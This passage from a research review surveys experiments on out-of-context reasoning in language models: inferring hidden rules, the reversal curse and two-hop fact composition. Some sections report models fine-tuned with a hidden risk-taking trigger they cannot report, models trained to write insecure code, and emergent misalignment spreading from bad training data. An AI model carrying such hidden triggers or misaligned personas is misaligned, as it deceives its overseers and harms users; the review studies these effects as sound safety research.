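GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on average in all four tasks that both attempted. In Coins, Parity Learning and Mixture of Functions, it was better only at answering the new kinds of question, not at predicting new examples of the training kind. This is weak evidence that the ability grows with size, because OpenAI has not disclosed how the two models differ. The Llama 3 results don't show a clear trend either. On Parity Learning, the model with 8 billion weights was better than the one with 70 billion at stating the variables' values, but the larger model was better at some of the questions that used those values.

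The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, by putting up to 200 relevant training documents in the prompt and having it answer without writing any reasoning. It essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning, and did worse than the fine-tuned models on the other two tasks. Going from 10 documents to 200 hardly helped. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning itself probably finds the hidden value. They doubt that a fine-tuned model recalls its training examples when asked and works out the rule then, because GPT-3.5 could not do so even with examples in the prompt. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since fine-tuning also used thousands more examples than the prompt could hold.

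Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable, especially for smaller models and complex structures, and as sensitive to the wording of the question. They picked tasks they expected to work, though almost everything they tried worked once they adjusted the difficulty. Each dataset was also clean and served one purpose. In pretraining, the clues to a hidden fact would be scattered among a huge number of irrelevant documents, which could make the inference harder, although the greater variety of text might help. In 2024 they thought models were unlikely to be able to do this where it would matter for safety. All of these runs used models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

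### Does fine-tuning only attach a name to an old concept?

The commenter who objected to calling this reasoning argued that pretraining has already built everything the model needs except a link from the function's name to the idea of the function. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 can discuss the function x − 176 if a user types it, so something in the network must represent that idea. On this account, the fine-tuned model's early layers process the function's name, its middle layers activate the idea of x − 176, and its later layers use that idea to answer the question. Each gradient update strengthens the link slightly, because the model predicts better when the name activates the right idea. Once the link is strong, the model can define the function in the same way as it could when a user typed it out. The model need not have seen x − 176 in pretraining, since it can also handle an idea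 as new as Gandalf as a Martian pirate.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, a different team from the one behind the grokking experiments, tested a similar idea on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W and trains two small matrices, A and B, alongside them. For an input x, the adapted part of the network outputs

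Wx + (α/r) · B(Ax)

where r, the rank, limits how many independent directions the added term can use, and α sets its strength. With r = 64, as here, the addition could point in very different directions for different inputs. Wang and colleagues found that it hardly did. They trained an adapter in a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 20 positions in a training example and 20 positions in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the vectors lay along the same line. The adapter was in effect adding one fixed vector, known as a steering vector, to the model's activations.

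The researchers then removed the adapter and added only that vector to the original model, which still answered questions about the hidden function correctly, although less reliably. Next they trained steering vectors from scratch, with no adapter. For the functions and cities, they added the vector only where the invented name appeared. These vectors did as well as the adapters or better. A fixed vector contains no procedure for multiplying numbers or recalling French food, so those abilities must come from the original network. The researchers offer what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis" that the model already represents the hidden concept, that many of its circuits use this representation, and that fine-tuning steers the activations towards it.

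The vector from a model trained to make cautious choices was partly readable. When Wang and colleagues decoded it as though it were the network's output, the top ten tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with "clarinet". The vectors for functions and cities showed no such pattern. If fine-tuning simply swapped the label for the concept, the vector for a hidden London should resemble the model's activations for "London" minus its activations for "City 12345". That difference works as a steering vector in early layers, but the learned vectors looked very different from it. On the Functions task, even repeated runs on the same function gave rather different vectors. Many directions can therefore call up the same concept, so it is too simple to assume that each concept has one ready-made direction.

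The evidence also has gaps. When Wang and colleagues put adapters in every layer, as ordinary fine-tuning often does, the model failed almost completely on the questions about functions and cities. They suspect that the single-layer version works better because it overfits less. In another task, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One fixed vector was enough to produce this behaviour, but the model could not report that it had a trigger. LoRA failed at the same question, so the result doesn't show whether some kinds of out-of-context reasoning need more than a steering vector. Wang and colleagues also hid only one city or function at a time, while Treutlein and colleagues' model learned 19 functions at once. Adding the same vector for all 19 names could not distinguish them, so in that case what training adds must at least depend on the name.

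One of the researchers behind *Connecting the Dots* replied to the commenter, accepting that the proposed mechanism could explain the results but adding that the models were much more reliable at predicting new training-style examples than at describing the rule. If the link to an existing concept were all that mattered, a model that learned to predict the outputs should also be able to write the definition, and often it could not. Another of the paper's researchers later compared the two abilities across the fine-tuned models and functions, and found a correlation of only about 0.16 between giving correct definitions and predicting outputs for inputs outside the training range. For the function 1.75x, one model was right on 82% of such inputs, and its predictions matched the true function much better than they matched its own definitions, which included 3.5x, 2x and 1.5x.

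The mechanism leaves open how much of this should be called reasoning. The steering results support the commenter's view that the model reuses what it already has, and they make it less surprising that the model can invert a function it has just learned. But the gradient updates still had to pick out Paris from thousands of noisy distances, none of which identifies Paris by itself. This is a modest kind of derivation during training, in which many observations lead to one conclusion that the model could already represent. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that training could go further by using each inferred pattern to infer the next, until the model had built up many patterns found nowhere in its data. Long chains of inference would depend on this, but none of these experiments tests it.

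### Rules about the model's own behaviour

The hidden rule can also be the model's own habit. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option, always rewarding the same kind of choice but never labelling it as risky or safe. They then asked the models to describe their attitude. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the model answers "Risk-seeking".

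Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained Gemma 2 9B to prefer risky gambles and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B to write insecure code. They also trained Gemma 2 27B to play a game in which it must get the other player to say a secret word, "ring" in one version and "spring" in the other, without saying it itself. They then asked each model about its behaviour, for example whether it writes secure or insecure code, or which word it wants the user to say. The table gives the share of answers that correctly describe the trained behaviour.

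| What the researchers trained | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapters in every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Smallest possible adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One steering vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The smallest adapter has rank 1, so Ax is a single number and the adapter can only add a scaled version of one vector. That was enough for the model to describe its risky choices and insecure code, and nearly enough for the word game. Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how the models answered before training, which matters for questions with only two possible answers. They do show that a vector trained on one habit does not make the model claim the other, since models given the wrong vector scored between 0.10 and 0.22.

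Researchers interpret such answers differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* says that a model needs privileged access to its internals to describe itself as risk-seeking, and suggests that the steering-vector result points to a mechanism of introspection. A simpler explanation is that a vector pushing the network towards the concept of risk makes it choose risky options and also makes the word "risk" more likely when someone asks what it prefers. The model could then give the right answer without examining itself. This explanation fits less easily with another result the same paper describes. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the attributes of each option, and the models could then report those weights accurately. A general push towards one concept would not explain how the models could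 report these arbitrary numbers.

Sometimes the hidden pattern is a whole character. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* describes how Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, after which it generally acted as if it were from the 19th century. The training documents were about birds, but a 19th-century speaker is a simple explanation for the old names.

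The best-known case is emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Most of this effect disappears if researchers present the same code as material for a security course, so what spreads seems to depend on the kind of speaker the documents imply. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides direct evidence that the persona is already in the model. It identifies a small set of directions in the activations that are present before fine-tuning and shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%. This is the same argument the commenter made about functions, applied to a persona.

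How far a persona spreads may be fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, varied the settings of fine-tuning and measured how often a model showed the trained persona inside and outside the training domain. They plotted both rates on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and the points fell roughly on a straight line:

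position of the rate outside ≈ a × position of the rate inside + b

Models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families fell on the same line. Changing the learning rate or length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by teaching the persona less well. Fine-tuning only the later layers changed the slope for unsafe behaviour. The model still learned the behaviour strongly in the training domain, but less of it carried over to other domains.

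## Can a model draw one-step conclusions from facts it was trained on?

Models can sometimes draw one-step conclusions from facts they were trained on, but they are much worse at this than at reciting the facts. In the experiments on hidden rules, thousands of examples pointed to one conclusion. In the experiments in this section, the training text states a fact outright, and the model has to go one step beyond it, for example by behaving as a description says, reversing a sentence or comparing two dates.

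### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, without any example replies. They then tested the models with 100 questions per chatbot. Each prompt gave the chatbot's name and a question, and they checked whether the model replied as that chatbot would.

In the first attempt, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% after training on 300 identical copies of each description, compared with 2% without fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. They then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the model scored 17% after training on these paraphrases. With the same amount of data but no paraphrases, accuracy was about 0%, even though the data also included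 worked examples from other chatbots.

The worked examples did help when combined with the paraphrases. The researchers added three more chatbots, each with a description and 50 examples of its replies, so that a model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. With the paraphrases, these examples and one particular prompt, the largest GPT-3 model averaged 37% across tasks, and the three smaller ones averaged 29%, 14% and 10%. Scores varied widely between tasks.

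| Chatbot | What its description told it to do | Accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | reply to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | give the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | give a country's international calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | give the sentiment of the input | 10% |
| Kakapo | pick out the name in the input | 10% |
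| Pangolin | answer in German | 0% |
| Albatross | answer incorrectly | 0% |

Every model, including the smallest, learned to recite the descriptions. Acting on them was harder, and larger models did it better. Part of their advantage is unrelated to out-of-context reasoning, since the smaller models also did worse on these tasks when the description was in the prompt.

The zero for German is surprising, because a harder version of the test sometimes did produce German answers. In that version, the prompt named only the chatbot's maker, so the model also had to recall which chatbot the company makes. Most scores were close to zero, and the best average was 9%, from a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights. But under one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the questions for the German-speaking chatbot in German. A score of zero on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a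 model has not learned the connection.

In a further experiment that supports the same point, later training built on a tendency too weak to matter in an ordinary test. A smaller LLaMA model had replied in German as Pangolin only 9% of the time. Berglund and colleagues trained such a model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens replies that earn a high score. The prompt asked for a film review, and the scoring program gave up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 for writing in German. After 500 updates, 88% of the replies were in German. A control model, whose earlier training had left out the descriptions of Pangolin, did not learn to reply in German.

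Paraphrases can help a model answer questions about facts it was trained on. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on invented biographies. A model that had read one biography of each person, and had practised questions about some of them, could answer only 9.7% of simple questions about the rest. A model that had read five reworded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled, could answer 96.6%. Their examination of the networks suggests that varied wording ties a fact more closely to the person's name. With a single wording, a network can learn the text by storing the fact as the continuation of one particular sentence.

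### The reversal curse

Two of the researchers came across a more basic failure while working on the chatbots. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each written in 30 versions that kept the same order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed.

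When the training text gave the description before the name, the largest model could produce the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name 0.1% of the time. When the training text gave the name first, the model could produce the description from the name 50.0% of the time and the name from the description 0.0% of the time.

A model might have learned something about the reverse direction without this showing in its most likely answer. To test this, the researchers took the facts taught with the name first, gave the model the description, and measured the probability of the correct name. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random name, both roughly 3 in 100,000. Across 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes, they found no significant difference between the correct name and a random one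 in any model. Using more data, other training settings or another family of models did not help either.

A model such as GPT-4 can easily conclude that B is A when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the failure isn't one of logic. Models predict what people write, not what is true, but that doesn't fully explain the failure either. People often state the same fact in both orders, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to one order after seeing the other.

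The pattern is similar but less extreme for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training text, and later training may have made the model less likely to discuss private people.

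The leading explanation starts from what the loss measures. For a sentence that names A and then B, it is roughly

loss = −log p(A) − log p(B | A)

where p(B | A) is the probability of B after the model has read A. The term p(A | B) is absent. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a gradient update changes how the network represents Daphne Barrington, so that her name now carries information about the film. It would be just as useful to change the representation of the film, but that would not improve the prediction at hand. They call the update "myopic" and offer the account only as a sketch. It does agree with earlier research on transformers, which suggests that they store a fact as an entry with a direction, where a key leads to a value and the value does not lead back.

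This is evidence against a strong form of the claim that models derive new facts during training. Inferring "B is A" from "A is B" is about as simple as inference gets, but models trained by gradient descent don't learn "B is A" when predicting the training text doesn't require it.

### What a change of training repairs

The failure depends on how a model learns to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-token prediction but trained on every text once forwards and once backwards, leaving names intact. They report far better results on reversal tasks than standard training with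 the same computation.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little sign that the right training lets a model grasp the fact behind both sentences. The paper compared ordinary next-token training with two alternatives. A masked language model hides some of the words in a sentence and predicts them from the words on both sides. Masked fine-tuning gives an ordinary model a sentence with a gap, followed by the complete sentence, and trains it to predict the complete one. Most training facts appeared in both orders, but the test facts appeared in only one. Models given ordinary training scored near 0% on the test facts.

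| Kind of fact | Masked language model | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, if training never hides A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets when training never required the model to fill in A, the item that comes first in the training sentence and is the answer to the reversed question. The successful methods added the p(A | B) term that ordinary training lacks, so the model practised the reverse lookup instead of having to infer it.

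Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the networks' activations for "A leads to B" and "B leads to A". These should be unusually close if the two directions shared one stored fact, but they were far apart. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the differences between activations to test whether a fact and its reverse differed in a consistent way. With masked fine-tuning, the classifier couldn't distinguish these pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. The network seems to have stored the two directions separately, although the test could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link between them remains possible.

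### Classifying and comparing remembered facts

Models also fail at one-step questions that don't require reversing a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small networks on biographies of 100,000 invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996. They then trained the networks on questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. The networks had learned the facts about the people in the test half and what the questions meant, but had never seen the answers for those people.

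In one task, networks had to determine whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. A network that could name everyone's birth month perfectly still failed after 25,000 training examples, although there are only 12 months to sort into two groups. In another task, networks had to determine which of two people had the better attribute, such as the higher-ranked university. With 100 possible values to rank, accuracy was barely above guessing after 2.5 million examples. Networks did well once they had learned to write out the month or the university before answering, but this training did not help when they had to answer immediately.

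Models could fail even to extract part of a fact. A network might give a person's full date of birth yet struggle to give the year alone, apparently because the biographies always put the month and day before it. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that the arithmetic is not the obstacle. GPT-4 can tell whether the sum of two small numbers in its prompt is even without writing out the sum, but it has difficulty doing the same with a number it must first recall.

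Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on real people, and they summarise the results in a shorter version of the work, *Physics of Language Models* (2025). GPT-4 gave the correct date of birth for 99% of 4,779 celebrities. It did much worse when asked, without a chain of thought, which of two people was born first, and its accuracy depended on how widely the birth years were spread.

| People compared | GPT-4's accuracy on who was born first |
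|---|---|
| Both born between 1900 and 1910 | 52.3% |
| Both born between 1900 and 1950 | 71.1% |
| Any two people in the set | 81.6% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A rough sense of someone's era is enough to know that Napoleon was born before Elvis Presley, which probably explains the higher scores for the wider ranges. It doesn't help with whether a birth month is even, a question GPT-4 got right 50.7% of the time.

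These figures are out of date, since they come from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Allen-Zhu and Li add that GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model still failed on such questions in October 2024, as did Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7, but they show only individual wrong answers for the first two and no figures for the rest. They think the limitation may be inherent to generative language models and hard to overcome by making models larger. The controlled experiments support the narrower claim that small networks don't learn the step efficiently even from plenty of examples, but they can't establish what the much larger models of 2026 do.

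### Varying the relation

In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) suspected that the several meanings of "is" in English had confounded the earlier results. They tested three exact relations instead: "smaller than", "equal to" and "is a proper subset of". They added new tokens to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained only the embeddings of these tokens. For example, they might train a model on v1 < v2 and v2 < v3, then ask it whether v1 < v3.

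With only the bare premises, Llama scored between 97% and 99% on true statements about pairs up to nine steps apart in the order. It scored 1% when the researchers reversed a pair to make the statement false, because it had seen only true statements in training and had learned to accept every statement. Across all the tests in this setting, it averaged 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers then added examples of related properties, including false statements. Llama's average rose to 65%, against 49% for a model that copies the balance of answers in the training data, and Mistral's rose to 60%. Llama did better on order when the items were further apart, with accuracy rising from 61% at two steps to 90% at nine, although a longer chain should be harder to follow link by link. This may be because each token has an approximate position on a scale, which would make distant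 tokens easier to tell apart than neighbours, as with GPT-4 and birth years. Consistent with this, the tokens' embeddings, averaged over ten runs, lay in sequence along a curve, much like Llama's own embeddings for the numbers from 0 to 99.

This conclusion seems to have been prepared during training. In the published version of *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) go further and say that the core of the reasoning takes place in training. They also acknowledge that the models mostly do better than chance but don't reason consistently from one question to the next.

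Shaki and colleagues blame the reversal curse on the ambiguity of "is", because Llama learned that equality works both ways, with 75% accuracy from the bare premises. This argument is weak because their question put both items in the prompt and asked for a yes or no, so the model never had to produce one item from the other. It may recognise a reversed statement but still be unable to retrieve the missing half. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also points out that the curse is not limited to relations expressed with "is". Examples include the relation between Tom Cruise and his mother, and the artificial relations in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment.

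In *Limited Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used simple facts and varied what the model had to combine. They trained Llama-2-13B on the birth years of invented people with names like XenoGlimmer, or on which of them were born in the same year. Each question required two of these facts, which appeared either in separate training texts or side by side in the same one.

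| Facts taught | Question | Guessing | Separate texts | Same text | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birth years of X and Y | Were X and Y born in the same year? | 50% | 50.8% | 51.8% | 100% |
| X's birth year, and that Y was born in the same year | When was Y born? | 5% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 100% |
| X was born in the same year as Y and as Z | Were Y and Z born in the same year? | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 89.3% |

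Harder versions, with "older than" or "one year older than", gave similar results, and so did four other models. Putting the facts next to each other made almost no difference (fifth column), although this should have been the ideal condition if training readily combined facts. Training on examples of complete inferences raised the three scores only to 56%, 7.5% and 59.5%.

Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 93.5% on judging whether two people shared a birth year, because the model could recall each year and then compare them. Accuracy on the other two tasks stayed close to chance because the model could not recall who shared a birth year with whom, retrieving the right person 0% of the time.

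Hu and colleagues compare this to the reversal curse. The way they taught the relations may explain it. The training questions contained both names and asked whether the two people shared a birth year, so the model never had to produce the second name from the first. As in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment, it could not retrieve what it had not been trained to predict. The second and third rows of the table may therefore reflect how the model stored the relations more than its ability to reason with them.

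Translation worked slightly better. When the model learned an invented person's birth year in English, and separately learned the German form of the name, it gave the correct year in German 18% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Its accuracy was 16.5% in Polish, but below 10% in most of the other seven languages.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Whether a model can draw the conclusion depends largely on whether the question starts with the same item as the training sentence. Models can get from Pangolin to German, or from an invented composer to his work, because training required them to predict the second item from the first. They fail in the reverse direction unless some of the training also requires it. Models could often invert the hidden arithmetic functions studied by Treutlein and colleagues, but those functions follow simple rules, unlike the link between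 a name and a film.

The difficulty also depends on what the model must do with a fact after recalling it. If a chatbot is described as giving the opposite of an adjective, the model already has that skill, and the chatbot's name only needs to trigger it. To tell whether someone's birth month is even-numbered, the model must recall October exactly and then classify it before writing anything. Comparisons fall in between, because a rough sense of the value is sometimes enough.

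The models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned readily extended arbitrary pairings, such as city and programming language, to new people. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks did worse at what looks like the same kind of task, learning that people born in October go with "even", although they had far more examples. But Allen-Zhu and Li mostly asked about facts stored during pretraining, not facts from the same round of fine-tuning, and they required the answer itself instead of a high rank for it. Either difference could matter, and the experiments were not designed to separate their effects.

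## Can a model join two facts it learned separately?

Language models can join two separately learned facts under some conditions, but they fail when an experimenter invents both facts and teaches each in a separate document. In the one-step tasks, a model had to recall a fact and use it. A two-hop question is harder because the model must use that fact to look up another. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", it must get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

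Real facts leave open whether the model did both lookups or had memorised the answer, so the clearest tests use invented ones.

### Two invented facts

For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains of three names. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They wrote each fact as a question and answer in 30 different wordings, because earlier work had found that paraphrases help models use what they learn. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these questions and answers.

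For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question, which asks for the city where the person's spouse was born. Some answers came after written reasoning and others came immediately. Counting each wording separately, the models had 13,500 examples of the skill they would need. For the other 243 chains, the training data contained only the two separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

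All four models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the test questions when they could write out the spouse's name first, although GPT-4o was worse at this than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

A model can learn to give the correct answer a higher probability without ever choosing it, so Balesni and colleagues also compared Llama's and Qwen's loss on the correct cities with their loss on cities shuffled at random among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so asking about Russ's spouse made Showing no more likely than any other city. Llama's direct answers also stayed at chance when the researchers trained it without the examples of written reasoning, or without any two-hop examples.

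### Are the facts in the wrong layers?

Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers, which could explain some of the failures. If layer 20 stores Russ's marriage to Hay and layer 10 stores Hay's birthplace, the network retrieves Hay's name only after it has passed the layer that holds the birthplace.

The order of facts across layers could not explain this many failures. If facts end up in random layers, the marriage is in an earlier layer than the birthplace in about half of the chains, so a model with no other problem should answer about 50% of the questions correctly, and more if it stores some facts in several places. The models scored close to zero.

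Balesni and colleagues tested the idea anyway by forcing Llama to store the facts in the right order. They updated only layers 0 to 12 when teaching it the marriages, and only layers 12 to 24 when teaching it the birthplaces. Then they trained all the layers on the two-hop questions, and repeated the sequence to limit forgetting. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but remained close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, which could partly explain the poor result.

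Next they tried to teach the first lookup directly, by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + c × bridge loss

The bridge loss was low if the activations in the tenth of Llama's 32 layers represented the right person at the end of a phrase like "Russ's spouse". One version checked whether the activations decoded to Hay, and another measured how similar they were to Hay's embedding. The model learned to produce the right bridge entity for the chains it practised on but not for the test chains, so it seems to have memorised an entity for each practice question instead of learning to look one up. Even if it had learned the first lookup, the bridge loss didn't train the later layers to use Hay's name to find a city.

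### Arrangements that work better

The models did better when both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document, with the marriage stated first. The accuracy of Llama's direct answers then rose above chance, and it stayed above chance when the researchers inserted a few sentences about the couple's height and love of climbing between the two facts. Inserting facts about other couples lowered the accuracy. With ten other couples, it fell to chance, although the loss was still a little better than chance.

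This is weak evidence that the model can join facts. When Russ and Showing appear in the same text, training the model to predict Showing can create a direct link from Russ to Showing, and the model then needs only one lookup to answer. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

Llama also scored above chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts mixed in with the facts about ten other chains. In this setup, it had to combine the facts but not retrieve them from memory.

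The best evidence comes from experiments that pair an invented fact with a real one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked for the release year or creator of her favorite language. Llama had learned about Scala in pretraining, but no document linked Nadia to the year or the creator. The researchers repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, on topics such as countries and programming languages, and asked 63 kinds of question.

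Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. If it had joined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have scored close to 65%, so it joined them roughly a third of the time. Its success varied a lot with the type of bridge entity. But a model cannot reach 20% here by memorising answers, so language models can do some two-hop reasoning without writing out intermediate steps.

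Balesni and colleagues found the result surprising. Models can succeed when only one fact in the chain is fine-tuned, so the failure with two is hard to explain by saying that fine-tuning stores facts in a form that is hard to reason with. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases do not explain the contrast.

### Why the second lookup fails

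Balesni and colleagues suspect that models struggle because the bridge entity has two roles. Learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to produce Hay as an output, while learning "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to start from Hay as an input. To answer the two-hop question in one forward pass, the model must use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, but that output may not have the form the second lookup needs. A written chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes Hay as a token and then reads it as input.

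Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used small networks to look for the cause of this failure. They rebuilt the dataset from the grokking experiment, which used most atomic facts in two-hop examples ("practised" facts) and presented the rest only on their own ("reserved" facts). Both facts in each of Balesni and colleagues' test chains were reserved, because no two-hop training example used them.

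The original experiment tested questions that combined two practised facts or two reserved ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested questions that combined one of each, and found that accuracy depended mostly on whether the second fact was practised. The table gives the accuracy of a standard eight-layer network and of looped networks that run the same layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network | Looped network, real facts in plain English |
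|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reserved | Practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Reserved | almost 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Reserved | Reserved | almost 0% | 84% | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results in the third and fourth rows to what the upper layers do during training. Suppose the network learns the single fact that Hay was born in Showing. The lower layers look up the answer, so the activations represent Showing by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn this into an output. In a two-hop question, the activations at layer 5 represent Hay, so the upper layers have to look up where Hay was born, which training on the single fact never required. If the fact also appeared as the second hop of some two-hop examples, the upper layers learned the lookup from those examples.

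The researchers first ruled out the lower layers as the cause of the failure. They took the activations that represented the bridge entity in a two-hop question and replaced them with activations for the same entity from a different fact. For instance, if Hay is Russ's spouse and also someone's teacher, the network should be able to use the activations for Hay from either fact. Early in training, this replacement usually made the answer wrong. Later, the network still answered correctly, first with activations from practised facts and then also with activations from reserved ones. These improvements coincided with the rise in accuracy in the first two rows of the table. Adding random noise at the same place made the answers worse, so the network was using this information. It had learned to represent an entity in the same way regardless of which fact led to it, including reserved facts.

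They then tested whether the upper layers do less work on single facts. They looked for a fixed grid of numbers W that could convert the activations at layer 5 into those at the last layer:

final activations ≈ W × activations at layer 5

This worked almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers only translate when recalling a single fact but still have some computing to do for two-hop questions. A more direct test blocked the upper layers from copying information from earlier tokens. The network still answered most single-fact questions, but its accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to nearly zero.

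If this account is right, teaching the upper layers the missing lookups should fix the failure. To test this, the researchers fed activations for a bridge entity and a relation straight into layer 6 and trained the upper layers to give the answer. They used only the reserved facts and no new two-hop examples, and accuracy improved substantially on the questions that had failed. This is stronger evidence than the linearity test because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

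A looped network does not need the extra training. Its top four layers have the same weights as its bottom four, so both halves can use whatever the layers learn about looking up single facts. The first pass must then produce output that the same layers can use as input. In the standard network, the bridge entity's activations at layer 5 did not resemble its activations at layer 1, with a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 means the same direction. In the looped network, the similarity was 0.81.

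The scores for looped networks depend on their design. A version modelled on Llama reached only 54% on the artificial data when both facts were reserved. An appendix gives about 60% for the GPT-style network on the same kind of question, compared with 84% in the table. The gap may be due to the number of layers, since deeper looped networks did better.

The account also fits the contrast between Balesni and colleagues' experiments. Their successful questions began with an invented fact and ended with a real one. During pretraining, a model has probably often had to recall something about Scala when the text described or implied the language without naming it, so the real fact would count as practised. The invented birthplaces had no such practice. Nobody has checked how often such text occurs in Llama's pretraining data, and Balesni and colleagues did not try chains with a real fact first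 and an invented one second, which should fail if the account is right. In their grokked networks, He and colleagues did find this asymmetry for new facts. Those networks already shared weights between layers. Looping therefore helps with reserved facts that were in the training data from the start, but it doesn't guarantee that a network can use facts it learns later.

### What happens when every token counts

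Most of these controlled experiments compute the loss only on the answer, whereas a real language model learns to predict every token of every sentence. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that this difference can undo a network's ability to join facts.

One artificial corpus described two separate groups of 500 entities each. It stated 5,000 atomic facts about each group, in sentences of the form "a's mother is b". It also contained 10,000 two-hop sentences of the form "a's mother's birthplace is c", all about the first group. The test consisted of two-hop questions about the second group, whose facts had appeared in training only as atomic facts.

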